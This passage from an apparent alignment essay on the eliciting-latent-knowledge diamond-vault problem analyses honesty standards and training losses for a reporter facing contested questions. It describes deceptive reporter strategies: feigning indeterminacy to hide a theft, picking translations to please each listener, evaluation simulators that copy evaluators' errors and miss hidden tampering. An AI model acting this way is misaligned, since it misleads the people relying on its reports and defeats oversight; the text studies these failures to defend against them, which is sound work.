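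The range stays 0.1 to 1 when those judges join. It shows that the answer depends heavily on the translation, but not which translation gives which number.

You also can't always tell from the range how likely A is to be indeterminate. Imagine two equally likely histories. Only judge 3 rejects A in the first, and only judge 1 rejects it in the second. The judges' credences are then 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so the range is 0.5 to 1, although A is certain to be indeterminate.

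Reporting the three credences about A's status avoids that mistake. They show that there is no chance of a plain "no" and only a 10% chance of a plain "yes", but they leave out the two-to-one split and the reason for it. The owner would learn more from a short explanation: "The control system has probably replaced the atoms. If sameness depends on form, this is certainly the same diamond; if it depends on matter, there is a 10% chance that it is."

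### Honesty conditions for the four rules

Each of the four rules replaces A with a question that has one answer, such as "What would most of the judges say?" The definition from Friedl and colleagues can then apply to the new question. A report is honest if it gives the answer the system thinks most probable, given its beliefs about what happened and which translations are admissible.

- Under supervaluation, "true", "false" or "indeterminate" is honest if the system thinks that status the most probable. In the 90/10 case, this is "indeterminate".
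- Under aggregation, an answer is honest if the system thinks it is the most probable result of the stated procedure. A majority accepts A in both histories, so the system can be certain that the majority's answer is "yes". An average is honest if the system calculates it from its real probabilities and the stated weights.
- Under consensus, "yes" or "no" is honest if unanimous agreement on that answer is the most probable outcome. Silence is honest if disagreement is the most probable outcome.
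- Under the rule of reporting every admissible translation, a report is honest if it contains every answer that the system thinks an admissible translation would give, and no others, with each answer matched to the right translation. For A, the most probable set is {yes, no}.

A report is truthful under the same conditions, except that these refer to what actually happened and which translations are actually admissible. If nothing has happened to the diamond, the reporter's "indeterminate" is honest but not truthful, like the referee's mistaken call.

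A best guess can leave out something important. If the system assigned a 51% probability to A being indeterminate and 49% to a thief having taken the diamond, reporting "indeterminate" would meet the condition. The owner would still want to hear about the possible theft, so the reporter should add probabilities whenever the less likely outcomes could matter to the owner.

These conditions also allow a reporter with the same beliefs to say "yes", "indeterminate", "yes and no" or nothing at all, depending on the rule. An owner who doesn't know the rule can easily misunderstand. Honesty towards her therefore needs a second condition: the reporter should not expect its report to give her a belief it thinks is false. This goes further than the definition of lying in Ren and colleagues, because it covers omissions and misunderstandings that the reporter foresees but doesn't intend. Some listeners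 will misunderstand even a careful report, so it is fairer to apply the condition only to mistakes that a short explanation could prevent.

### Five possible answers

Suppose the owner knows nothing about the panel and asks about A in the 90/10 case.

| What the reporter does | The belief it matches | What she is likely to conclude | Is it honest towards her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "yes" | Most judges would say yes | Nothing has happened to the diamond | No |
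| Says "70% yes" | The average over histories and judges is 0.7 | There is a 30% chance that someone has swapped it | No |
| Says "indeterminate" | A is 90% likely to be indeterminate | Something odd has happened, and the answer depends on the meaning of "same" | Mostly, though it omits the 10% chance of a plain yes |
| Stays silent | The judges probably disagree | The predictor doesn't know | Only if she knows what silence means |
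| Says "yes, its form has never been broken" | A is certain if sameness follows form | Nothing has happened to the diamond | No |

The last answer is the hardest to fault, because every word of it is true. It would be honest if she had already said she cares only about form, or if her contract defined the diamond that way. Otherwise, the reporter can expect her to think the diamond is untouched, to which it assigns a probability of only 10%.

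"Indeterminate" is the best of the five, but it is honest only if she understands the word. If she takes it to mean that the evidence is unclear, she may pay for a laboratory test that can't settle her question.

### Feigned indeterminacy

A reporter could also claim indeterminacy where the judges agree. Suppose a thief has replaced the diamond with a glass copy and the predictor has detected the swap. Every judge would say that there is no diamond on the pedestal, but when the owner asks whether there is one, the reporter replies that it depends on what the owner means by "diamond".

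Under supervaluation, this reply is a lie, because it falsely implies that some admissible translation makes the answer "yes". Under consensus, the reporter could mislead her by staying silent, without making any false statement. Requiring a consensus reporter to say "the judges disagree" rather than stay silent is safer, because it then can't give a false excuse without making a false statement.

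A test that counts only lies would miss evasive answers, which MASK records separately. In the reported results, no model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6%, so it must have evaded the question, refused to answer or shown no consistent belief in more than a quarter of cases. A model with a low rate of lying can therefore still give many unhelpful answers.

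The best defence is to make the reporter support any claim of indeterminacy with two translations that give different answers, so that other people can check whether both are admissible. For A, the reporter can offer one translation based on form and another based on matter. For the glass copy, it would need a meaning of "diamond" that includes glass, which contradicts settled use. The check is harder when the two translations differ only in a concept that people lack. The owner can still ask about events she understands, such as whether anyone has carried a stone out of the vault, and the reporter could hide the theft only by lying about them.

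This defence doesn't stop a reporter from exaggerating how likely the indeterminate case is. If the predictor gives theft and replacement equal probabilities but the reporter gives replacement 90%, the reporter's probability is false even if both translations it offers for A are admissible. To look for this error, people would have to compare the reporter's past probabilities with outcomes they could check.

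### Choosing the translation that pleases the listener

The opposite abuse is to hide a real disagreement by choosing whichever translation the listener would prefer, as subvaluationism would allow. A reporter who tells the owner "yes" and her insurer "no" is using two translations, because no single translation makes both answers true. A judge who switched meanings like this would lose her place on the panel, and a reporter should meet the same standard. Keeping Williams's running record would be enough to hold a reporter to that standard within one conversation, but here the record would have to cover every conversation about the stone.

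A reporter can honestly give different answers to different people, as long as the translation depends on what each listener means and not on what she hopes to hear. For example, if one contract defines the diamond by its form and another by its matter, the reporter should say "yes" to someone asking about the first and "no" to someone asking about the second.

It can be hard to tell whether a reporter chose a translation because the owner meant it or because it gives the "yes" she hopes for, since she may also prefer the meaning that produces that answer. One test is to change the facts so that the two translations swap answers. Suppose the control system had instead taken the diamond apart and rebuilt it from the same atoms a week later. The answer would then be "no" if being the same diamond depends on continuous form and "yes" if it depends on matter. A reporter that used the form translation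 because the owner meant form would still use it and answer "no". If it switched to the matter translation, it was choosing the translation for its answer.

### Disclosing the rule

Suppose the reporter explains in advance that it answers as most of the three judges would. A "yes" to A then means that at least two judges accept A. The reporter is certain of this, and the owner knows that one judge may disagree. A one-word answer that would have misled her without the explanation can therefore be honest. She still doesn't know about the atoms, but she knows she can ask whether the judges were unanimous.

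Disclosure helps less with "70% yes". Even if the owner knows that the number is an average over histories and judges, she can't tell how much of the missing 30% comes from a possible theft and how much from the meaning of "same".

The explanation protects her only if someone fixes the voting rule and the choice of judges before the reporter has the judges' answers. On statement C (our diamond was kept safe), for example, premise-based voting gives "yes" and conclusion-based voting gives "no". A reporter that could choose the rule or the judges each time could describe its procedure accurately and still choose which answer to give.

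She must also understand the explanation. A line in a manual she has never opened doesn't change what she concludes from "yes", and the reporter may know that. It could avoid the problem by adding one sentence to its answer: "The judges probably disagree, because the control system has probably replaced the atoms."

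## Training a reporter to each standard

A reporter can follow a rule only if training has made it do so. Training requires labels. Nobody can ask an idealized judge for one, so the labels have to come from people who know less than the judges would.

### Stand-ins for the judges

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get better labels than people could give from the video alone. A trusted person could operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. She could then label what happened, because she knows what she planned. AI assistants could also help her understand more of the predictor's knowledge. Developers might train these assistants through *debate*, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers before a person, or *amplification*, which divides a hard question into parts small enough for people to check.

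A contested question such as A (it is the same diamond) would need labels from many reviewers. They would have to study the same history separately, with different assistants and in different orders, and record their verdicts before comparing notes. If the panel splits two to one for "yes", the share of "yes" verdicts in 100 independent reviews will usually fall between 57% and 76%. Reviews that share an assistant or a textbook provide less information. If the correlation between any two reviews is 0.1, 100 of them provide only about as much information as nine independent ones.

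Using language models as reviewers would be cheaper, but the models may be too similar to one another. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) studies the effective size of a panel of language models. It also distinguishes estimating the distribution of human labels from recovering one hidden true label. Developers want the distribution of the judges' verdicts on the constitutive reading, and the hidden label on the evidence reading.

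### Error and indeterminacy in the same split

Reviewers can disagree because the question is contested or because some of them made a mistake. Suppose a share s of admissible judges would say "yes", and each reviewer gives the wrong answer for her own translation with probability e. The expected share of "yes" reviews is

s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e.

If s is 2/3 and nobody makes mistakes, this comes to 2/3. It also comes to 2/3 if every judge would say "yes" but a third of the reviewers get it wrong, so we can't tell from the number alone whether the question is contested or hard.

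Asking each reviewer again after she has forgotten her answer would help developers estimate e. Reviewers who never make mistakes always give the same answer both times, while those who make random mistakes a third of the time do so only 5/9 of the time. Developers can also estimate e from factual questions, such as how many of the original atoms remain. If e is 10% and 63% of reviewers say "yes" to A, the formula gives s as about 2/3. This assumes that reviewers make mistakes about A as often as they do about the atoms.

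Neither method catches a mistake that a reviewer makes every time. Asking reviewers for their reasons is a better way to find these mistakes. For example, answering "yes" is a mistake if the reason is "because nobody touched the atoms", but not if it is "because the structure lasted". *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) describes a similar procedure, in which annotators explain their labels and a second round of review checks whether each label is valid.

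Statistical models can help with this. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a test of whether a set of labels better fits one shared truth or several valid interpretations. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, use information about annotators' backgrounds to remove careless labels while keeping systematic disagreement. On artificial data containing such disagreement, their model recovered the correct labels better than traditional aggregation methods. In the vault, the order in which reviewers studied could serve as their background, but a mistake shared by everyone who read the same book would also look like systematic disagreement.

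Reviewers' mistakes most affect the standards that depend on unanimity. If 100 reviewers each independently have a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting D (a diamond is on the pedestal), there is a 63% chance that at least one does. A consensus reporter trained on the raw reviews would often be silent about D, and a supervaluationist one would often call it indeterminate. These mistakes would almost never change a majority vote.

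### Labels from a randomly drawn judge

Suppose developers solve these problems and can label A with the verdict of a judge drawn at random from the panel of three. The label is "yes" two thirds of the time. What the reporter learns depends on the loss. Under *0–1 loss*, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0. "Yes" has an expected loss of 1/3 and "no" has 2/3, so the reporter learns to say "yes".

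Under *log loss*, the reporter gives a probability r for "yes" and loses −log r if the label is "yes" or −log(1 − r) if it is "no". Its expected loss is

L(r) = −(2/3) log r − (1/3) log(1 − r).

The derivative of the expected log loss is zero when (2/3)/r = (1/3)/(1 − r), which gives r = 2/3. The reporter therefore learns the share of the panel that says "yes". If the developers had first replaced the three verdicts with the majority verdict, every label would be "yes" and log loss would push r towards 1.

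Log loss also mixes the judges' disagreement with uncertainty about what happened. In the earlier case where the atoms have probably been replaced, the best value of r is the average, 0.7.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a reward for both correct answers and accurate confidence. With labels from randomly chosen judges, a reporter trained this way would say "yes" to A with a confidence of 2/3. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training on the full distribution of labels, which estimates the probability of each label better than one annotator's vote does. Both methods suit aggregation, and the second would tell the owner what share of the panel chose each label.

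In practice, a model may not reach exactly 2/3. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) finds that a distribution is harder to learn when probability is spread more evenly over possible next words, partly because it takes more of the model's capacity to store. Some common training methods also favour a single answer. According to *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025), language models are optimised to predict majority labels, especially when their training rewards answers that a program can check.

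Another option is to predict each judge separately. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) does this for judgments of sexism in several Arabic dialects, using a model with one output for each of the three annotators who labelled a dialect. It also reports that an earlier model, which learned a representation of each annotator, improved performance on six of the eight datasets in its benchmark. In the vault, one output per judge would keep each judge's answers to A, B and C connected, so the reporter could apply any of the four rules. However, the annotators in these studies are ordinary people who may have made mistakes.

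### ARC's pairwise loss

Christiano and colleagues propose a more forgiving loss. To score an answer, the developers generate an alternative. The answer gets a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse than the alternative, and 0 otherwise. For D, "no" is unambiguously worse than "yes", so "no" gets a loss of 1. For A, neither answer is unambiguously worse, so both get 0.

This loss is meant to avoid penalizing an honest reporter for failing to copy arbitrary features of human answers, and it works well for a plain theft. But it lets the reporter give either answer to A, or give different people different answers. Some other part of training may then determine what the reporter says. For example, if people also rate its answers for helpfulness, it may learn to say what each listener wants to hear.

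Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. If the diamond is still in the room, giving its being there a probability of 10% may not be *unambiguously* worse than giving it 90%. They suggest sampling many yes-or-no answers from the reporter and scoring those. A reporter that said "no" to D in 90% of the samples would then average a loss of 0.9. Sampling doesn't help with A, because every sample gets a loss of 0.

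Evaluators could decide that "yes" is unambiguously worse than "yes if sameness follows form, no if it follows matter". The loss would then favour the labelled answer whenever it was the alternative. But the evaluators would be applying the fourth rule, which the loss doesn't require.

Contested questions may not reach the training data. Christiano and colleagues suggest reducing errors by training an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, then keeping only the labels that people are still confident about. A good critic would raise the problem of the atoms, and people would stop being confident about A.

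### Rewarding silence

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trains models with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. It suggests a λ of 1 for homework and 100 for medical diagnosis. With a label from a random judge, the expected reward for saying "yes" to A is

2/3 − λ/3,

so silence is better once λ is greater than 2. In general, the reporter should answer only if its confidence is above λ/(1 + λ).

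When λ is k − 1, this matches the threshold List and Pettit give for avoiding contradictions among k statements, (k − 1)/k. If λ is 1, the reporter contradicts itself about A, B and C, as it does under majority voting. A λ larger than 2 prevents the contradiction. But no finite λ makes the reporter require exact consensus, since even at 100 it would overrule one dissenter among 1,000 judges.

*TruthRL* (2025) uses the same kind of reward with λ equal to 1. During training, a language model produces several replies to each question, and the algorithm compares each reply's reward with the group's average. If one reply is wrong and three are silent, the average is −1/4, so silence scores above average and training favours it. Silence became more common in groups that contained only wrong and silent replies, and less common in other groups. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To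 Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across several models and datasets, changing the reward for silence directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and false answers.

*KARL* (2026) describes how this training can also fail when a fixed reward of this kind leads a model to stop answering. Once the model declines to answer in every reply in a group, all the rewards are equal and it has nothing to learn from. A consensus reporter in this state would be silent about theft as well as about A.

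These methods are relevant to the consensus standard, but they mostly train models to give no answer when their confidence is low. A reporter trained this way might say nothing if the predictor gave a theft a 60% probability, even though the owner needs to know that probability. To train a reporter to meet the consensus standard, developers would have to reward silence only where reviewers disagree for admissible reasons.

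### Rewarding a report of the split

For supervaluation, developers could use the reviews to label each statement "true", "false" or "indeterminate". Under 0–1 loss on these labels, the reporter would learn to call A indeterminate. Under log loss, it would learn a probability for each label. If the atoms have probably been replaced, it would give 90% to "indeterminate" and 10% to "true", which is much more informative than 0.7.

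For the fourth rule, the training target can be the set of admissible answers. Let T be that set and R the set the reporter gives. A simple loss is

Loss(R, T) = a × (answers in T missing from R) + b × (answers in R that are not in T).

With a and b both equal to 1, the losses are as follows.

| Report | Loss on A, where T = {yes, no} | Loss on D, where T = {yes} |
|---|---|---|
| {yes} | 1 | 0 |
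| {no} | 1 | 2 |
| {yes, no} | 0 | 1 |
| No answer | 2 | 1 |

The weights matter when the reporter is uncertain whether a question is contested. Suppose it assigns probability q to T being {yes, no} and 1 − q to T being {yes}. Reporting {yes} has an expected loss of qa, and reporting both answers has one of (1 − q)b. The reporter should therefore give both if q is greater than b/(a + b). This threshold is 50% with equal weights, but only 10% if a missing answer is weighted nine times as heavily as a surplus one.

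Most existing scores for sets assume that only one member is correct. *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (2019) describes several, including a precision score that gives 1/n to a set of n answers containing the correct one. If a random judge supplies the correct answer to A, {yes} has an expected score of 2/3 and {yes, no} always scores 1/2, so the reporter learns to leave out judge 3's answer. Another common score, F₁, gives 2/(1 + n), so the two reports tie at 2/3. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (October 2026) still described the goal as covering the correct class without making the set unnecessarily large.

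In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train language models to give several candidate answers in one reply, ideally with a confidence for each. Their examples include ambiguous questions and medical diagnoses, where further tests might leave only one candidate. The format suits the fourth rule, but the reporter would still have to explain whether its answers differ because the facts are uncertain or because the question has more than one meaning.

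*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) comes closer. Its model lists interpretations of a question and gives an answer to each. The reward depends on how many of the correct answers in the training data the model finds, and it penalises extra answers when only one is correct. But the reward doesn't check which interpretation each answer is paired with, so a reporter that said "no if sameness follows form, yes if it follows matter" would get full marks on A despite having both labels backwards. A better reward would score each answer together with its translation, or each complete row of a joint report.

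| Training signal | What the reporter learns to say about A | Closest standard |
|---|---|---|
| Random judge's verdict, 0–1 loss | Yes | Aggregation by majority |
| Random judge's verdict, log loss | 2/3 | Aggregation by shares |
| ARC's pairwise loss | Either "yes" or "no" | None of the four |
| Random judge's verdict, reward for silence with λ above 2 | Nothing | Consensus |
| Labels that include "indeterminate" | Indeterminate | Supervaluation |
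| Set loss | {yes, no} | Every admissible translation |

### A simulator for the whole panel

A suitable loss determines which answer scores best in training, but the developers also need the reporter to reach that answer by translating the information represented in the predictor. A human simulator instead predicts what one person would conclude from the observations, and a reporter could do the same for a whole panel. In the earlier notation, this *panel simulator* replaces each judge's translation c_j with c_j\*, which maps a history to what judge j would infer from the video and the log of actions, and then applies whichever rule the developers chose.

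Suppose the training data includes a case where the log clearly shows reviewers that the atoms were replaced, and the reviewers split two to one. The panel simulator predicts the same split, so it matches the direct translator's report under every rule. After training, the control system replaces the atoms in a way that no reviewer could detect.

| Rule | Visible replacement, both reporters | Hidden replacement, direct translator | Hidden replacement, panel simulator |
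|---|---|---|---|
| Supervaluation | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | True |
| Aggregation by shares | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Consensus | Silence | Silence | Yes |
| Every admissible translation | {yes, no} | {yes, no} | {yes} |

With majority voting, both reporters would answer "yes" to A in all of these cases. If a thief hacked the camera and took the diamond, the panel simulator would also report D as true under every rule.

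Predicting a panel is not much harder than predicting one person. The simulated judges see the same evidence and differ only in how they use words, so the simulator can predict once what they would all believe happened, then apply each judge's meanings of the words. Similar models already exist for ordinary annotators. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, describes *jury learning*, a 2022 method that predicts individual annotators' votes and groups them into juries of a chosen composition.

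Better reviewers don't remove the problem. Christiano and colleagues consider a reporter that reasons as well as possible within the best model of the world that people and their assistants can understand. It would match every label those reviewers could give but miss tampering that relied on something outside that model. They think such gaps in the model are plausible because training a predictor may be a more efficient way to gain some kinds of knowledge than any process people can follow.

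If reviewers also use the "indeterminate" label when they can't tell what happened, a simulator will learn that it means "people would be confused". It might then call a theft indeterminate because the log was hard to read.

### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their theorem concerns an evaluator who rewards an agent for matching the evaluator's best guess, and it makes these assumptions:

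- The evaluator makes no mistakes in the situations used for training.
- The evaluator does make mistakes in at least one other situation.
- The training strategy is *indifferent* between agents that do equally well in training. As far as the developers know, it might produce any agent that behaves optimally there.

The strategy may produce an *evaluation simulator*, which reports what the evaluator would believe, instead of an honest agent. The proof compares an agent that tries to give the most probable answer with one that tries to match the evaluator. The evaluator is always right in training, so the same behaviour is best for both goals. An agent that matches the evaluator perfectly therefore does as well in training as an honest one, and an indifferent strategy may select it. That agent repeats the evaluator's mistakes when the evaluator is wrong.

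Friedl and colleagues assume that every question refers to one variable, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover A. But the proof doesn't depend on that variable's values. For a fixed panel and rule, the variable could be the correct report, such as "indeterminate" or {yes, no}. If reviewers give the correct report throughout training and a wrong one elsewhere, the same argument applies, so changing the standard doesn't avoid the theorem.

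The result is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some further technical conditions, every agent that performs optimally is then an evaluation simulator. For example, reviewers who always overlook thefts at night would train a reporter to omit them. Random mistakes are less harmful, because the agent's best guess about the evaluator's answer can still be its best guess about the truth.

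The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't establish how likely a dishonest agent is, and training might often produce honest ones. It also doesn't apply to strategies that select between agents using something besides their behavior in training. Friedl and colleagues suggest using *interpretability* methods, which examine a model's internal workings, to provide feedback.

### Looking inside the model

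Christiano and colleagues tried to penalise dishonest reporters for how they compute their answers. In one proposal, the penalty increases with the amount of computation the predictor has to do before the reporter can read what it needs. This should favour a direct translator over a human simulator, because the direct translator can read that a thief has taken the diamond before the predictor has finished working out the video, which the human simulator needs.

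They also found a counterexample, in which a robber hacks the camera and only later decides whether to steal the diamond. The predictor can compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether the robber takes it. A reporter that stops once the predictor has computed what people will believe can then answer sooner than an honest one.

The choice of standard makes some difference here. The predictor may have no belief about A itself, but it must keep track of the atoms and the crystal structure. A report that gives a separate answer for each translation is therefore easier to compare with the predictor's internal state.

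*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* relies on evidence that models often hold relevant knowledge before they express it reliably, including earlier work that found truth-related directions in models' internal activity. But its method still trains the model's outputs, so the theorem is a reason for caution. The model might represent an "ideal" evaluator as a panel that knows about the atoms, or as one that just watches the video very carefully.

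### A 2026 test of elicitation methods

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for getting true answers out of language models without correct labels for the task. Some used no labels, and others used labels only from a much easier task. Several trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The models were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, which are well behind current models.

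In one test, the methods had to identify which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct. When the prompt added that a professor agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Changes to punctuation or verb tense had much smaller effects. In another test, the prompts asked whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly all the methods gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. A reporter built with these methods might likewise report the owner's opinion of the diamond instead of the predictor's knowledge, whichever of the four standards it was meant to follow.

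A third test involved finding malicious sequences of computer commands, a task that resembles finding rare thefts. A method's score was the probability that it ranked a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing scores 0.5. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, only a probe trained on the easier task scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 on the larger Llama model but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

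The test closest to A mixed solutions to maths problems with political claims about what people ought to do. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and intermediate scores to the political claims. Some methods ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time. To see whether they were also less confident about the political claims, Canavan and colleagues measured the share of the total variation in scores that came from differences among the maths solutions. This share would be 50% if a method treated both kinds of statement alike, and close to 100% if it gave the political claims nearly identical scores in the middle of the range. It was below 60% for every method without correct labels for the task.

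One of the methods, Contrast-Consistent Search, trains a probe to give confident and opposite answers to a statement and its negation. This training does little to encourage intermediate scores for either side of a contested question. For comparison, Canavan and colleagues also used methods with correct labels. They gave a probe a target of 0.5 for political claims, and they gave a prompted model examples labelled "indeterminate". The probe separated the two kinds of statement well.

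These results are most relevant to supervaluation and consensus, which both require a reporter to recognise that a question is contested. They suggest that it won't learn this reliably from easy questions alone, and that explicit labels can help. The 0.5 target is closer to aggregation, and it gives a contested claim the same score as a factual claim the model knows nothing about. The contrast between the test's two kinds of statement was also unrealistically sharp, and some methods learned only which dataset a statement came from. People who disagree about politics usually differ over values, whereas judges 1 and 3 differ over the meaning of "the same diamond". None of the tests required a method to list the admissible answers or match them to translations, so they provide little evidence about the fourth rule.
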